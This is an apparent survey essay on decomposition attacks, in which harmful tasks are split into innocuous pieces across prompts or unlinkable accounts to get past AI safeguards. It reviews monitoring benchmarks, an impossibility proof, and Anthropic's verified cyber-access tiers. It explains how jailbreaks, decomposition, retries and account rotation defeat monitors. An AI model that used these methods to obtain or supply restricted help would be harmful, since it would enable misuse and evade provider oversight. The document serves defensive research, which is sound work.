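A benchmark for misuse should include only tasks on which the attacker needs the protected model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) introduces a benchmark based on this idea, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. It assumes the attacker has a weak model that answers anything and access to a strong model with safeguards. Uplift is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 25% of the tasks alone and the two models together complete 50%, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

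Each task has to meet two conditions:

- Strong models with safety training refuse it. If they answered it directly, the attacker would have no reason to split it up, and the test would say nothing about safeguards.
- Weak models fail at it. If they could do it, the attacker wouldn't need the strong model, and blocking the request would prevent nothing.

Older tests fail one condition or the other. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, most of the models tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak.

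Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones. They kept the 4,042 on which several capable models gave the same answer, since a question that no model can answer can't measure help. Claude refused 1,227 of those. The weak models usually got only a small part of the remaining questions wrong, which left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the original pool, and some cybersecurity questions.

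GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already answered 64.7% correctly, was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than to decomposition. Decomposition seems to help most against the models that refuse most. It lowered accuracy on questions that models answer freely, so the gain came from avoiding refusals rather than from solving a hard problem in smaller steps.

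The safeguards still had some effect, since GPT-5 answered only about 48% of the pieces. The scores are also fairly rough, because each of the 50 questions moves the result by two percentage points, guessing gets some right, and the "correct" answer is the one the capable models agreed on. Making a weapon also requires much more than choosing the right option on a biology question.

### Single prompts and whole histories

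Brown and colleagues then tested whether detectors could recognise the pieces. They report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. After extra training on examples of the same attacks, those scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76. A defender would rarely have such close examples of a real attacker's requests, and even with them, the model detected the pieces much less reliably than the jailbreaks.

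The stateful version judges users instead of prompts. It scores each prompt separately and keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones in a buffer, however old they are. A language model then reads the buffer and decides whether the prompts suggest misuse. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard read the buffer, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. More context helped mainly when the model could reason about it. The lower figure in each pair is for ranking prompts and the higher is for ranking users, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the gain with Llama 3 70B is big enough to take seriously.

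The buffer is meant to deal with users who send many harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Suppose a user sends 400 requests, eight of which belong to a harmful project. The latest 30 requests will include 0.6 of the eight on average. A buffer of the 30 most suspicious requests will hold two or three of them, if the scores follow bell curves with an AUC of 0.76. It still misses most of the harmful requests, because the scores rank many harmless requests as more suspicious. Brown and colleagues found that adding enough harmless requests still raised false positives significantly for every detector they tried.

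Their monitor also needs a stable identifier, such as an account. They acknowledge that attackers can rotate accounts, but argue that doing so costs money and may itself look unusual.

### Reading a conversation as it grows

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, an ICLR 2026 paper by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, is much more optimistic. It introduces DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems. Each task also has a version split into harmless-looking pieces, and these versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

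The proposed monitor is a small language model that runs outside the agent. After each request, it reads all the user's requests so far and judges whether together they amount to something harmful. The monitor can infer very little from a request to list a company's new employees. If the user then asks for a message to those employees, in the payroll office's name, requesting their passwords, the purpose is fairly clear.

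The paper calls defence with this monitor "surprisingly easy". With a carefully written prompt, the monitor reached a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when attackers inserted many unrelated tasks.

A defence's success rate has to be read alongside the number of harmless conversations it stops. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors of this kind on DecomposedHarm's agent tasks and allowed them to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, generated 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations by playing both the agent and its tools.

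In the main comparison, Gemma 4 also served as the monitor. It caught 78% of the harmful conversations when it judged each of the agent's messages alone, and 94% when it also saw the conversation so far, with the same limit on false positives. This is probably the clearest measurement of what a monitor gains from seeing earlier requests. Monitoring with the prompts from the DecomposedHarm paper also caught about 94% or 95%, so that paper's headline figure seems to hold up if a provider can accept that many false positives.

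Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the monitors raised their first flag at the right time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. A monitor that judged the user's overall intention did so in 17% of harmful conversations, one that judged the agent's actions did so in 43%, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was still doing preparatory work.

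This scoring overstates the problem with early flags. A provider would rather learn of a harmful conversation too soon than too late, and the test already counts mistaken flags on harmless conversations separately. But preparatory work gives a reviewer little evidence, so an early flag is a better reason to watch a conversation closely than to ban the user.

Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of the conversations on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent had done nothing wrong. A provider that monitors accounts might still want some of these flags, because a refused attempt is evidence about the user.

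Judging actions also works better against indirect prompt injection, where the user is innocent and has no harmful intent to detect. On these attacks, the monitor that judged actions scored an AUC of 0.985, while the one that judged intentions scored 0.52, barely better than chance. The action monitor lost less than 0.01 AUC on split tasks.

### Grouping anonymous requests by meaning

A monitor that reads a conversation or an account history needs to be told which requests belong together. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work without this information. It receives a single stream of anonymous requests from all users and looks for those that contribute to the same harmful goal.

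It uses two encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, so a computer can measure how close two texts are. One encoder places requests close together if they say nearly the same thing. This doesn't help much with split tasks, because their pieces may be about quite different subjects. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the other encoder to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together. They included the original harmful request in training as a common point for its pieces to cluster around. The training also moved the harmful groups away from harmless requests, but it didn't move harmless requests toward one another, so those stayed spread out.

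TwinGate handles each new request in three steps:

1. It looks for an earlier request that says nearly the same thing. If there is one, TwinGate repeats the earlier verdict.
2. If there isn't, it uses the trained encoder to find the closest earlier request. If the two are close enough, it blocks the new one.
3. It stores the new request and the verdict.

The first piece of a new harmful goal normally gets through because TwinGate has nothing to match it with. In one test, TwinGate first blocked a request at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. When TwinGate blocked only after matches with three earlier requests, the share of goals it caught fell from 77% to 51%. This stricter rule would also give the attacker more answers before the first block.

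This kind of monitor is stateful, but it doesn't evaluate individual users, so two people who send the same text at the same moment get the same verdict. A nursing student could have a question blocked because a stranger asked a related one an hour earlier, and TwinGate can't tell whether three related questions came from one person or three. That distinction matters in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), which re-tests monitors that cannot link accounts.

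Sun and colleagues built a dataset of more than 3.62 million requests, including the pieces of 8,681 harmful goals. TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful goals it had not seen in training, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The 76% includes goals for which it blocked only the last piece. They also ran an automated attacker that could react to blocks. It succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. When the attacker had a full copy of the system, it succeeded 18% of the time.

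A monitor based on the DecomposedHarm approach, which read a fixed window of recent requests, blocked more than 10% of harmless requests, nearly 100 times as many as TwinGate at the same detection rate. The comparison is probably unfair to the older monitor, which was designed to follow one conversation. In a stream that mixes many users' requests, its window would contain mostly requests from unrelated users.

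TwinGate's speed is a more convincing advantage. Its encoders are small and process each request once, so four graphics processors could handle more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for larger filters on the same hardware. But one processor's memory held only about 6 million past requests, and at that rate it would fill up in about an hour. Sun and colleagues merged similar old entries to save space, and detection remained good with one entry for every four requests. The same memory could then cover about four hours, whereas some of the campaigns that Anthropic reported lasted for weeks. A provider could buy more memory, but Sun and colleagues note that keeping requests for long conflicts with users' privacy.

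### From synthetic tasks to real traffic

| Study | What the monitor sees | What it must know about accounts | Models tested | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts | Which requests come from the same user | Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama 3 70B as monitors | AUC of 0.79 and 0.86, against 0.76 and 0.71 for single prompts |
| *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* | The user's requests so far in one conversation | Nothing beyond the conversation | A small monitor; attacks on GPT-4o | 93% defence success |
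| Pramod and colleagues | The agent's actions and the conversation so far | Nothing beyond the conversation | Gemma 4 26B for these figures, plus other models | 94% caught, against 78% for single messages, with up to 10% false positives |
| Sun and colleagues | Earlier requests from all users | Nothing | Two small encoders | Over 76% of goals caught, under 0.2% of harmless requests blocked |
| Kothamasu and colleagues | No monitor; the agent sees one piece at a time | Nothing | Seven agents | Refusals fall from 88–96% to 6–17% for six of them |

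The rows use different units. TwinGate's false positive rate of 0.2% applies to single requests, while the 10% applies to whole conversations, so TwinGate's rate is not necessarily 50 times better. If its mistakes were independent, someone who sends 100 harmless requests would have about an 18% chance of being blocked at least once, and a programmer who sends 1,000 would have about an 86% chance.

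Misuse is also far more common in these tests than in real traffic. About half of the conversations in the test by Pramod and colleagues were harmful, so roughly nine in ten flags were correct. If only 100 in a million conversations were harmful, the same monitor would catch 94 of them and could flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

If the provider's staff could read only 1,000 flagged conversations, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The benchmark is too small to show how many attacks the monitor would still catch at that rate, because a single mistaken flag among its 583 harmless conversations is already 0.17%. TwinGate's much larger dataset is better suited to measuring rare mistakes.

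But that dataset is probably too easy in another respect. Sun and colleagues removed any request from the harmless group that its source or a guard model had labelled unsafe. This kept out harmful material, but it would also have removed many legitimate questions from security testers and virologists. These are the people a safeguard is most likely to block by mistake, so the false positive rate for them could be well above 0.2%. The test by Brown and colleagues has the opposite bias, since even its harmless users ask about hazardous subjects. A monitor might do better on ordinary traffic, where most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

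The harmful examples are artificial too. Models wrote the pieces of the split tasks, often starting from well-known lists of harmful requests. TwinGate takes some of its goals from HarmBench. Weak models can already handle these goals, so catching them doesn't show that the monitor would deny an attacker any uplift. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of resistance to a deliberate adversary. Sun and colleagues did test their monitor against adversaries, but only with automated methods that they chose themselves.

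Real investigators also have evidence that these monitors never receive, such as payment cards, servers and outside tips. The experiments may therefore underestimate what a provider can find by combining a monitor with its account records. For the same reason, they are more useful for comparing ways of reading text than for predicting how many campaigns a provider would catch.

*Magnet* (2026) proposes that monitors track what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, instead of trying to infer intent from each session. This would help with users who spread a project over several weeks and never state its purpose. It still wouldn't distinguish a criminal group from a security team that had built up the same abilities for its clients.

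A provider could get more realistic figures by inserting artificial attack campaigns into a copy of its own traffic and giving reviewers a fixed number of flags to read. Although the attacks would still be invented, the harmless requests would be real, including those from professionals whose work resembles an attack. The provider could report how many of the inserted campaigns its reviewers found and how many honest customers they investigated.

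## A proof of what monitoring cannot do when accounts cannot be linked

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a preprint from August 2026, works out what even an ideal monitor could achieve against an attacker who spreads a task over accounts that the provider cannot connect. Testing existing monitors cannot establish this limit, because someone could always build a better one. The preprint's lead author, Bowen Sun, also led the work on TwinGate, one of the monitors it tests.

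### What the ideal monitor knows

The proof concerns decomposition attacks on tasks that the provider's model refuses and the attacker's own model can't do alone. Ordinary users request the same pieces the attacker does for their own work, but none of them collects every piece of a harmful task.

Sun and colleagues give the monitor almost everything it could use. It has a complete record of past requests, unlimited computing power, and data showing which requests share an account and which accounts the provider can link through other records. It identifies without error which piece each request would supply. It must allow or block each request before the answer goes out. Any limit on this monitor also applies to weaker monitors with the same information.

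The monitor can't identify who will combine the answers. Two accounts are unlinkable if nothing in the provider's records connects them, even if one person controls both. In campaigns that providers have reported, investigators usually found some connection, such as a shared server or payment card. The proof concerns what a provider can still do when the attacker leaves no such connection.

### Two worlds with the same traffic

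Suppose three accounts each ask for a small program. One program reads addresses from a spreadsheet, another puts names into a letter, and the third sends messages at set times. In one possible world, the accounts belong to a charity, a dentist and a choir. In another, they all belong to a fraudster who joins the programs together to send phishing emails. (A real fraudster would hardly need a model for this, and the tasks in the preprint are harder.)

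The wording, timing and account details are the same in both worlds, so any monitor that relies on them makes the same decisions in both. If it allows all three requests, it does no harm in the first world and helps a fraudster in the second. If it blocks the letter program, it stops the fraud in the second world but turns away the dentist in the first.

An action-level safeguard has to treat two people alike if they send the same words. The two-worlds argument extends this limit from a single request to the provider's whole record of traffic. Memory helped the monitors in the earlier experiments because the pieces of an attack arrived in a conversation or account they could follow. Here the monitor has a record of all three requests but still can't determine whether they belong together.

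More analysis of the same traffic doesn't help either. The provider could draft each reply and inspect it, summarise the account's history or examine the model's internal activations. All of these depend on the same requests, so the results would match in both worlds. An output filter might still make a reply less useful to everyone, but it couldn't reveal where the reply will end up. Evidence from outside the traffic could, such as a bank's report that the three accounts share an owner.

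This part of the argument is hard to dispute because it follows from the assumption that the traffic is identical. Showing how closely real attackers resemble ordinary users requires separate evidence.

### The price of stopping a single attempt

The provider can still protect itself by refusing some of the pieces, but this also turns away ordinary users who want them. Suppose an attacker requests each of a task's three pieces once, and 9, 4 and 19 ordinary users also request them, respectively. Refusing any one piece stops the attack, so the provider should refuse the one that only 4 ordinary users want.

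The provider then sees five requests for that piece and can't tell which is the attacker's. Refusing all five would stop the attack but also turn away four ordinary users. If the provider is willing to turn away only one ordinary user on average, it can refuse all five requests a quarter of the time and answer all five otherwise. The attacker then succeeds 75% of the time. Refusing individual requests instead would be no more efficient, since each has a one in five chance of being the attacker's.

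Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor with this information can do better. In general:

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the number of ordinary requests that the provider expects to refuse during one attack campaign. D is the number of ordinary requests for each task's least-requested piece, added up over all the tasks. In the example, D is 4 and B is 1, which gives 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The "max" only keeps the result from falling below zero when the provider refuses more than it needs to.

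Protecting more tasks means refusing more ordinary requests. If the provider also wants to stop a second task, whose least-requested piece has six ordinary users, D rises to 10. Refusing five ordinary requests on average would then leave each task with a 50% chance of success. The provider should use the same coin toss for both tasks, so that it blocks both or neither. With separate tosses, an attacker who tried both tasks would complete at least one 75% of the time instead of 50%.

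D depends heavily on how common the pieces are. If 9,999 ordinary users want the rarest piece of a task, refusing one of them lowers the attacker's chance of success by only 0.01 percentage points on average. If only one ordinary user wants it, refusing that person stops the attack completely. Protecting against a task that needs an unusual laboratory method should therefore require refusing far fewer ordinary users than protecting against one made up entirely of common programming work. This supports Redwood Research's view that a provider can restrict biology more easily than programming.

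### When people can ask again

The formula changes if people can repeat a request after a refusal:

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − β/(d(R − (R − 1)β)))

- R is the largest number of times anyone asks for a piece, including the first attempt. Ordinary users also ask again after a refusal.
- β is the share of ordinary requests for these pieces that the provider refuses, counting repeated requests separately.
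- d is D expressed as a share. For each task, take the share of ordinary users who want its least-requested piece, then add these shares up.

Sun and colleagues' test set has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces. If one ordinary user wants each piece, d is 91/365, or about 0.249. If the provider is willing to refuse 1% of ordinary requests, the minimum attack success rate with one attempt is 1 − 0.01/0.249, or about 96.0%. With five attempts, the denominator becomes 0.249 × (5 − 0.04), or about 1.237, and the minimum rises to about 99.2%.

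Attack success rises because the provider must now refuse a piece up to five times to withhold it. Ordinary users who want that piece are also refused five times each, so the provider can withhold pieces only about a fifth as often without exceeding its limit on refusals.

This somewhat overstates the harm of retries, because someone who gets five refusals for the same request has probably not suffered five times as much as someone who gets one. The preprint also gives a version that counts each ordinary user once if all their attempts fail. If the provider accepts turning away 1% of users on this measure, attack success stays at 96.0% however many attempts people make.

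Retries are a bigger problem for real monitors, which may treat a reworded request as a new one. Unless such a monitor blocks every version of at least one necessary piece, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. But blocking every version would turn away every ordinary user who needs that piece. The attacker learns which requests fail, but the provider can't learn from its refusals because it doesn't find out whether it turned away an attacker or an ordinary user.

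### Stable accounts and new ones

The provider can do much better if ordinary users keep the same accounts while the attacker opens new ones, because it can then withhold one piece of each task from accounts it has never seen. In the most favourable case Sun and colleagues consider, all the ordinary requests for a piece come from one long-standing account. The provider refuses that account only once, when it is new.

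This rule stops every single-attempt attack while refusing about 0.80% of the preprint's full set of 11,393 ordinary requests, or one request per task. If every ordinary user also arrives with a new account, the same protection requires refusing 17.54%, or 1,998 requests. Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes, refusing 1% of ordinary requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the results fell between 36% and 91%.

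The usefulness of an account's history depends on how a service's ordinary users behave, which the provider can measure. A service for companies that have been customers for years may be able to treat new accounts with suspicion, but a free chat service with a constant flow of new users would turn away many people who had done nothing unusual if it did the same.

This rule works against an attacker who has only new accounts and doesn't adapt. With the same 1% limit, the retry formula gives an attack success rate of 37% for two attempts and 92% for 16, even in the most favourable arrangement. As before, this counts every repeated refusal separately.

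A rule against new accounts would probably also miss attackers who use stolen API keys, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's report did. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested existing types of monitors. They started with 500 invented programming tasks with unauthorised aims, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They fully screened 491 of these, and 262 met their conditions. The final set contains the 91 tasks with at least ten matched requests for every piece.

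A matched request asks for the same piece as the attacker's request, but in an innocent setting. Models wrote these requests, and automatic tests checked that the answers did the same job. For each piece, the researchers rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising a particular style. They also used 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

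They compared ten policies, including one that blocked nothing and one with an exact list of which piece each request supplied. The other eight were monitors, including versions of several from the earlier experiments. A policy counted as usable if it refused at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

| Policy, with one attempt per piece | Attacks that succeed | Matched ordinary requests refused |
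|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact recognition of pieces, all accounts counted together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact recognition of pieces, each account counted separately | 100% | 0% |
| Provider knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

No tested policy stopped attacks reliably within both limits. On task types the monitors had not seen in training, the policies within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them succeed within two attempts.

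In the two rows with exact recognition, the policy that counts everyone's requests together stops every attack but mistakes unrelated users for an attacker. The policy that counts each account separately makes no such mistakes, but it misses an attacker who uses a new account for every piece. Knowing who combines the answers solves both problems. The last row follows from the definition of the tasks and is not an experimental result.

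The 97.6% figure is weaker evidence of what a good monitor could do, because four of the monitors used a very small language model and read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched requests were typically over 6,000 characters long, and in nearly all of them the excerpt ended before the user said what they wanted. Sun and colleagues report these problems. Better monitors would probably recognise more of the pieces, but even the policy with exact recognition has to refuse 22.3% of the matched requests.

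Two monitors did well on first attempts when the test gave them a signal they could use, with one letting through about 9% and the other none. When the attacker could ask for each piece a second time, both let through about 99%. This result is stronger evidence about retries than the formula, because it doesn't depend on how one counts refusals.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The researchers deliberately created many ordinary requests for exactly the pieces an attacker needs, and they don't claim to know how common such requests are in real traffic. When they included only one matched ordinary request per piece in the test on unseen tasks, the best monitor within the limits let 40% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, instead of nearly all.

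The share of ordinary requests refused is much smaller when measured over all traffic. In one simulation, 0.061% of ordinary requests asked for any of the pieces. The policy that recognises pieces exactly and counts all accounts together would have stopped every attack while refusing about one ordinary request in 6,500. A provider might reasonably accept that. Sun and colleagues object that including unrelated requests lowers the percentage without helping the people turned away, who would still have about a quarter of their requests for these pieces refused. Both figures are useful, since the first describes the effect on the service and the second describes the effect on people who do this kind of work.

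The attacks in the test also work better than many real ones would. Even without a monitor, only about 53% of the screened tasks worked when the researchers put the pieces together. They excluded the failures, which makes sense for testing monitors, but a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which plans would work.

In the proof, creating a new account takes no time or money, but replacing a real one takes at least some of both. The monitors also see only requests, while real investigators get help from outside tips.

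The proof assumes that only attackers collect all the pieces of a harmful task, which makes linking accounts look more useful than it is. A hired security team may need all the pieces too, and linking its accounts wouldn't show whether its client had given permission.

### Whether real attackers look like ordinary users

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* offers some evidence that accounts can often be linked. Its monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and asks a language model to examine the suspicious groups. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while stopping 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught about 55% at the same false positive rate.

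The same study had six people attack the monitor for two months, using more than 1,000 user identities. They tended to reuse variations of the same attack, so the monitor could connect their attempts across accounts by features that the attempts shared and ordinary requests lacked. The study's harmless conversations were general programming and web tasks, and many probably looked quite different from the attacks. The monitor's advantage over an ordinary one shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the researchers say it does not solve the problem.

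The preprint doesn't seem to have a published reply. But *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reaches a similar limit for campaigns that copy a model through many accounts. Suppose a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like such a campaign in one week out of ten. A monitor that raises false alarms in at most 1% of weeks can then detect the campaign in at most 10% of weeks, because any rule that flags the campaign also flags the ordinary group in the weeks when they behave alike.

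Khilar also considers campaigns that only partly resemble ordinary use. A small difference makes detection slower but not impossible. If the attacker cuts the evidence available each week to a tenth, the monitor needs about ten times as many weeks to detect the campaign with the same confidence. Slow detection is some help against a campaign that runs for months, but not against an attacker who needs only a few answers.

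In tests on real chatbot conversations, Khilar's monitors caught simple copying campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. The attacker's accounts made up 14–50% of the monitored accounts, far more than a large provider would face. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both reliable and accurate enough to use.

Blending in also reduced how much the copied model learned. Campaigns that escaped every monitor taught it at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did, though this result comes from one small model and one mathematics test. Sun and colleagues' attacker doesn't face this tradeoff, because the pieces are ordinary requests to begin with. The same may be true of the copying campaign that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, which forwarded requests from real customers. If that traffic looked just like other customers' traffic, no monitor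 that reads only requests could have separated the two.

The limit also differs from an older result about filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. That is a limit on computation, so a filter with unlimited time might still succeed. Sun and colleagues' monitor has unlimited time and fails because the requests don't contain the information it needs.

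### What would escape the limit

Sun and colleagues list several measures that fall outside their proof, because they either give the provider new information or restrict what people can do with the answers:

- **Linking accounts reliably.** The provider can then keep one record of all the pieces a person has received.
- **Making new identities costly.** Payment requirements, rate limits and reputations that take time to build make it harder to use a new account for every piece.
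- **Learning what happened to the answers.** Trusted reports of results, or records of who received an answer, can show that several pieces reached the same person.
- **Controlling how people use the answers.** The provider can restrict an agent's tools, run code only in an isolated environment or authorise work only on particular systems.

Limiting retries alone would achieve little, since in the worked example it lowers attack success only from 99.2% to 96.0%. Costly identities should help more, because an attacker who can't afford a new account for every piece has to reuse accounts, and the provider can then see the pieces sent from the same account together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* similarly recommends stronger identity or payment checks to make monitors with memory more useful. Controlling answers works only while they stay on the provider's systems,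 so it suits agents better than chatbots that hand over finished code.

Linking also works better when the provider starts with partial evidence. In one of Khilar's tests, the monitor received 30% of a campaign's accounts and found 96–100% of all the accounts involved. The monitor also had the campaign's size and a threshold chosen with hindsight, so a real provider should expect to find fewer. Still, a few payment cards shared between accounts might be enough to start a search, which the provider could continue by monitoring requests.

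Some of these measures conflict with privacy. *STAR* (2026) describes a system that limits how much each person uses a service without letting the service connect one visit to the next. It assumes that an identity check at registration has already stopped people from opening several accounts. A provider could use such a system to cap the number of answers per person, but it could no longer see which pieces each person had collected.

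Even perfect linking would cover only one company's accounts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes another monitor for split tasks, acknowledges that gaps remain when a user has identities with several providers. If someone gets two pieces from one company and a third from another, neither company sees all three. To close that gap, the companies would have to share information about their users, including many who had only asked for one harmless piece.

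## Verified access: different limits for different users

Providers usually have to infer who controls an account from traces such as payment cards and servers. With verified access, they check who the user is in advance. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is probably the best-documented example. The company expanded it on 6 October 2026 and has since added its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to the program.

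### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

The expansion merged two programmes that Anthropic had run for six months. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* explains that Project Glasswing let organisations that secure critical software use the Mythos models. The original Cyber Verification Program gave approved security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models.

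Glasswing was very selective at first. It started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The 150 that joined in June included power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its wide safety margin, to the public a week after the June expansion.

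Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the figures come from 33 reports, and that fewer than half of the organisations shared how many flaws they had patched. When Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, a wider effort to support defenders, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The discoveries show that defenders used the access heavily, but the flaws they found remain dangerous until someone fixes them.

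### What each tier allows

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Testing firms, in-house and government red teams (staff who simulate attacks) | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity, the applicant's security work, basic account security | Also proof of testing experience, stricter security, background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems and the need for fewer limits, reviewed with the US government |
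| What it unblocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Also penetration testing and exploit development | Also tests of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| What stays blocked | Most offensive work | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems | Fewest blocks, but the general prohibitions still apply |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

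In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. But a prohibited request isn't necessarily blocked. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval under the original programme within days. He thought the remaining ban on writing ransomware was "more of a suggestion" than a hard control.

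Red Team applicants have to provide the most specific evidence. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. In-house and government teams also have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

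The programme thoroughly checks who is doing the work, but it relies mostly on the applicant's word that the work is authorised. A genuine firm can still have an employee who tests a system without permission.

Approved organisations also need separate permission to use their access for customers. Under the managed-service option, a firm's staff can use Claude on a client's systems, but the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Without these rules, an approved company could resell its access to thousands of people Anthropic had never checked.

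Anthropic has adjusted the programme since October. It initially aimed to answer applications within seven business days, but the target for Defense Access is now two days. Red Team reviews have a two-week target but are taking longer because of high demand. Anthropic has also begun accepting applications for some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

### How the user's status changes the verdict

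Suppose three users ask Claude to write an exploit for the same flaw. One has an ordinary account, another has Defense Access and the third has Red Team Access. A classifier can correctly label all three requests as exploit development. The account's tier then determines which rule applies to that label, so the first two users are meant to be blocked and the third is meant to get an answer.

The user's status determines which action-level rules apply. The system can therefore treat identical requests from different users differently, which it couldn't do using the text alone. It still has to evaluate each request, because it should block a request for Claude to deploy ransomware even from a Red Team user.

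AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved in the afternoon. The researcher's skills and purposes were presumably the same at both times, but Anthropic knew more about the researcher by the afternoon.

Approval changes only the cybersecurity rules. A penetration tester with the highest tier of access gets no extra help with virology, because passing a check in one field is little evidence of competence or need in another. Approved users can still run into false positives, because the classifier may put permitted work in the wrong category.

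### Matching credentials to kinds of output

Wybitul proposed a more general version of this idea in 2025. The provider would define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and a classifier would check whether the model's output fell into one of them. Users would see output in a category only if they had the credentials for it. The provider would publish the requirements so that people could get their credentials ahead of time.

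The scheme would start with two levels. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an organisational email address and confirmation from an authorised representative of the institution. Outside companies that already do identity checks would handle the verification.

If someone without credentials asked for clearly restricted material, the model would refuse and explain which verification they needed. In borderline cases, the model would answer and the provider would log the exchange for later review. Verified users would get the restricted material, with logging in the background. The model would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

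The classifier could be a separate program, but a small one may miss things that a much stronger model writes. Wybitul suggests putting specialist knowledge in a small module inside the model, behind a gate that the model learns to open when a task requires that knowledge. An open virology gate would then trigger the credential check. Researchers have shown the underlying training method only in smaller models, so this part of the proposal is still theoretical.

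Wybitul says the scheme would prevent unauthorised users from carrying out decomposition attacks. That is true only if at least one necessary piece of the task falls into a restricted category. A biology project probably has such a piece, but a request to make an existing program run faster could count as general programming, which anyone may ask for. Also, institutional credentials show where people work, which is weak evidence of what they intend.

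### Fifty attempts per tier

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on multi-stage cyber operations under two settings, one with the default safeguards and one for verified users. The default safeguards blocked every attempt. The test used CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten challenges, and Help Net Security reports the results of 50 attempts in each setting.

| Setting | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
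|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the attempt | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

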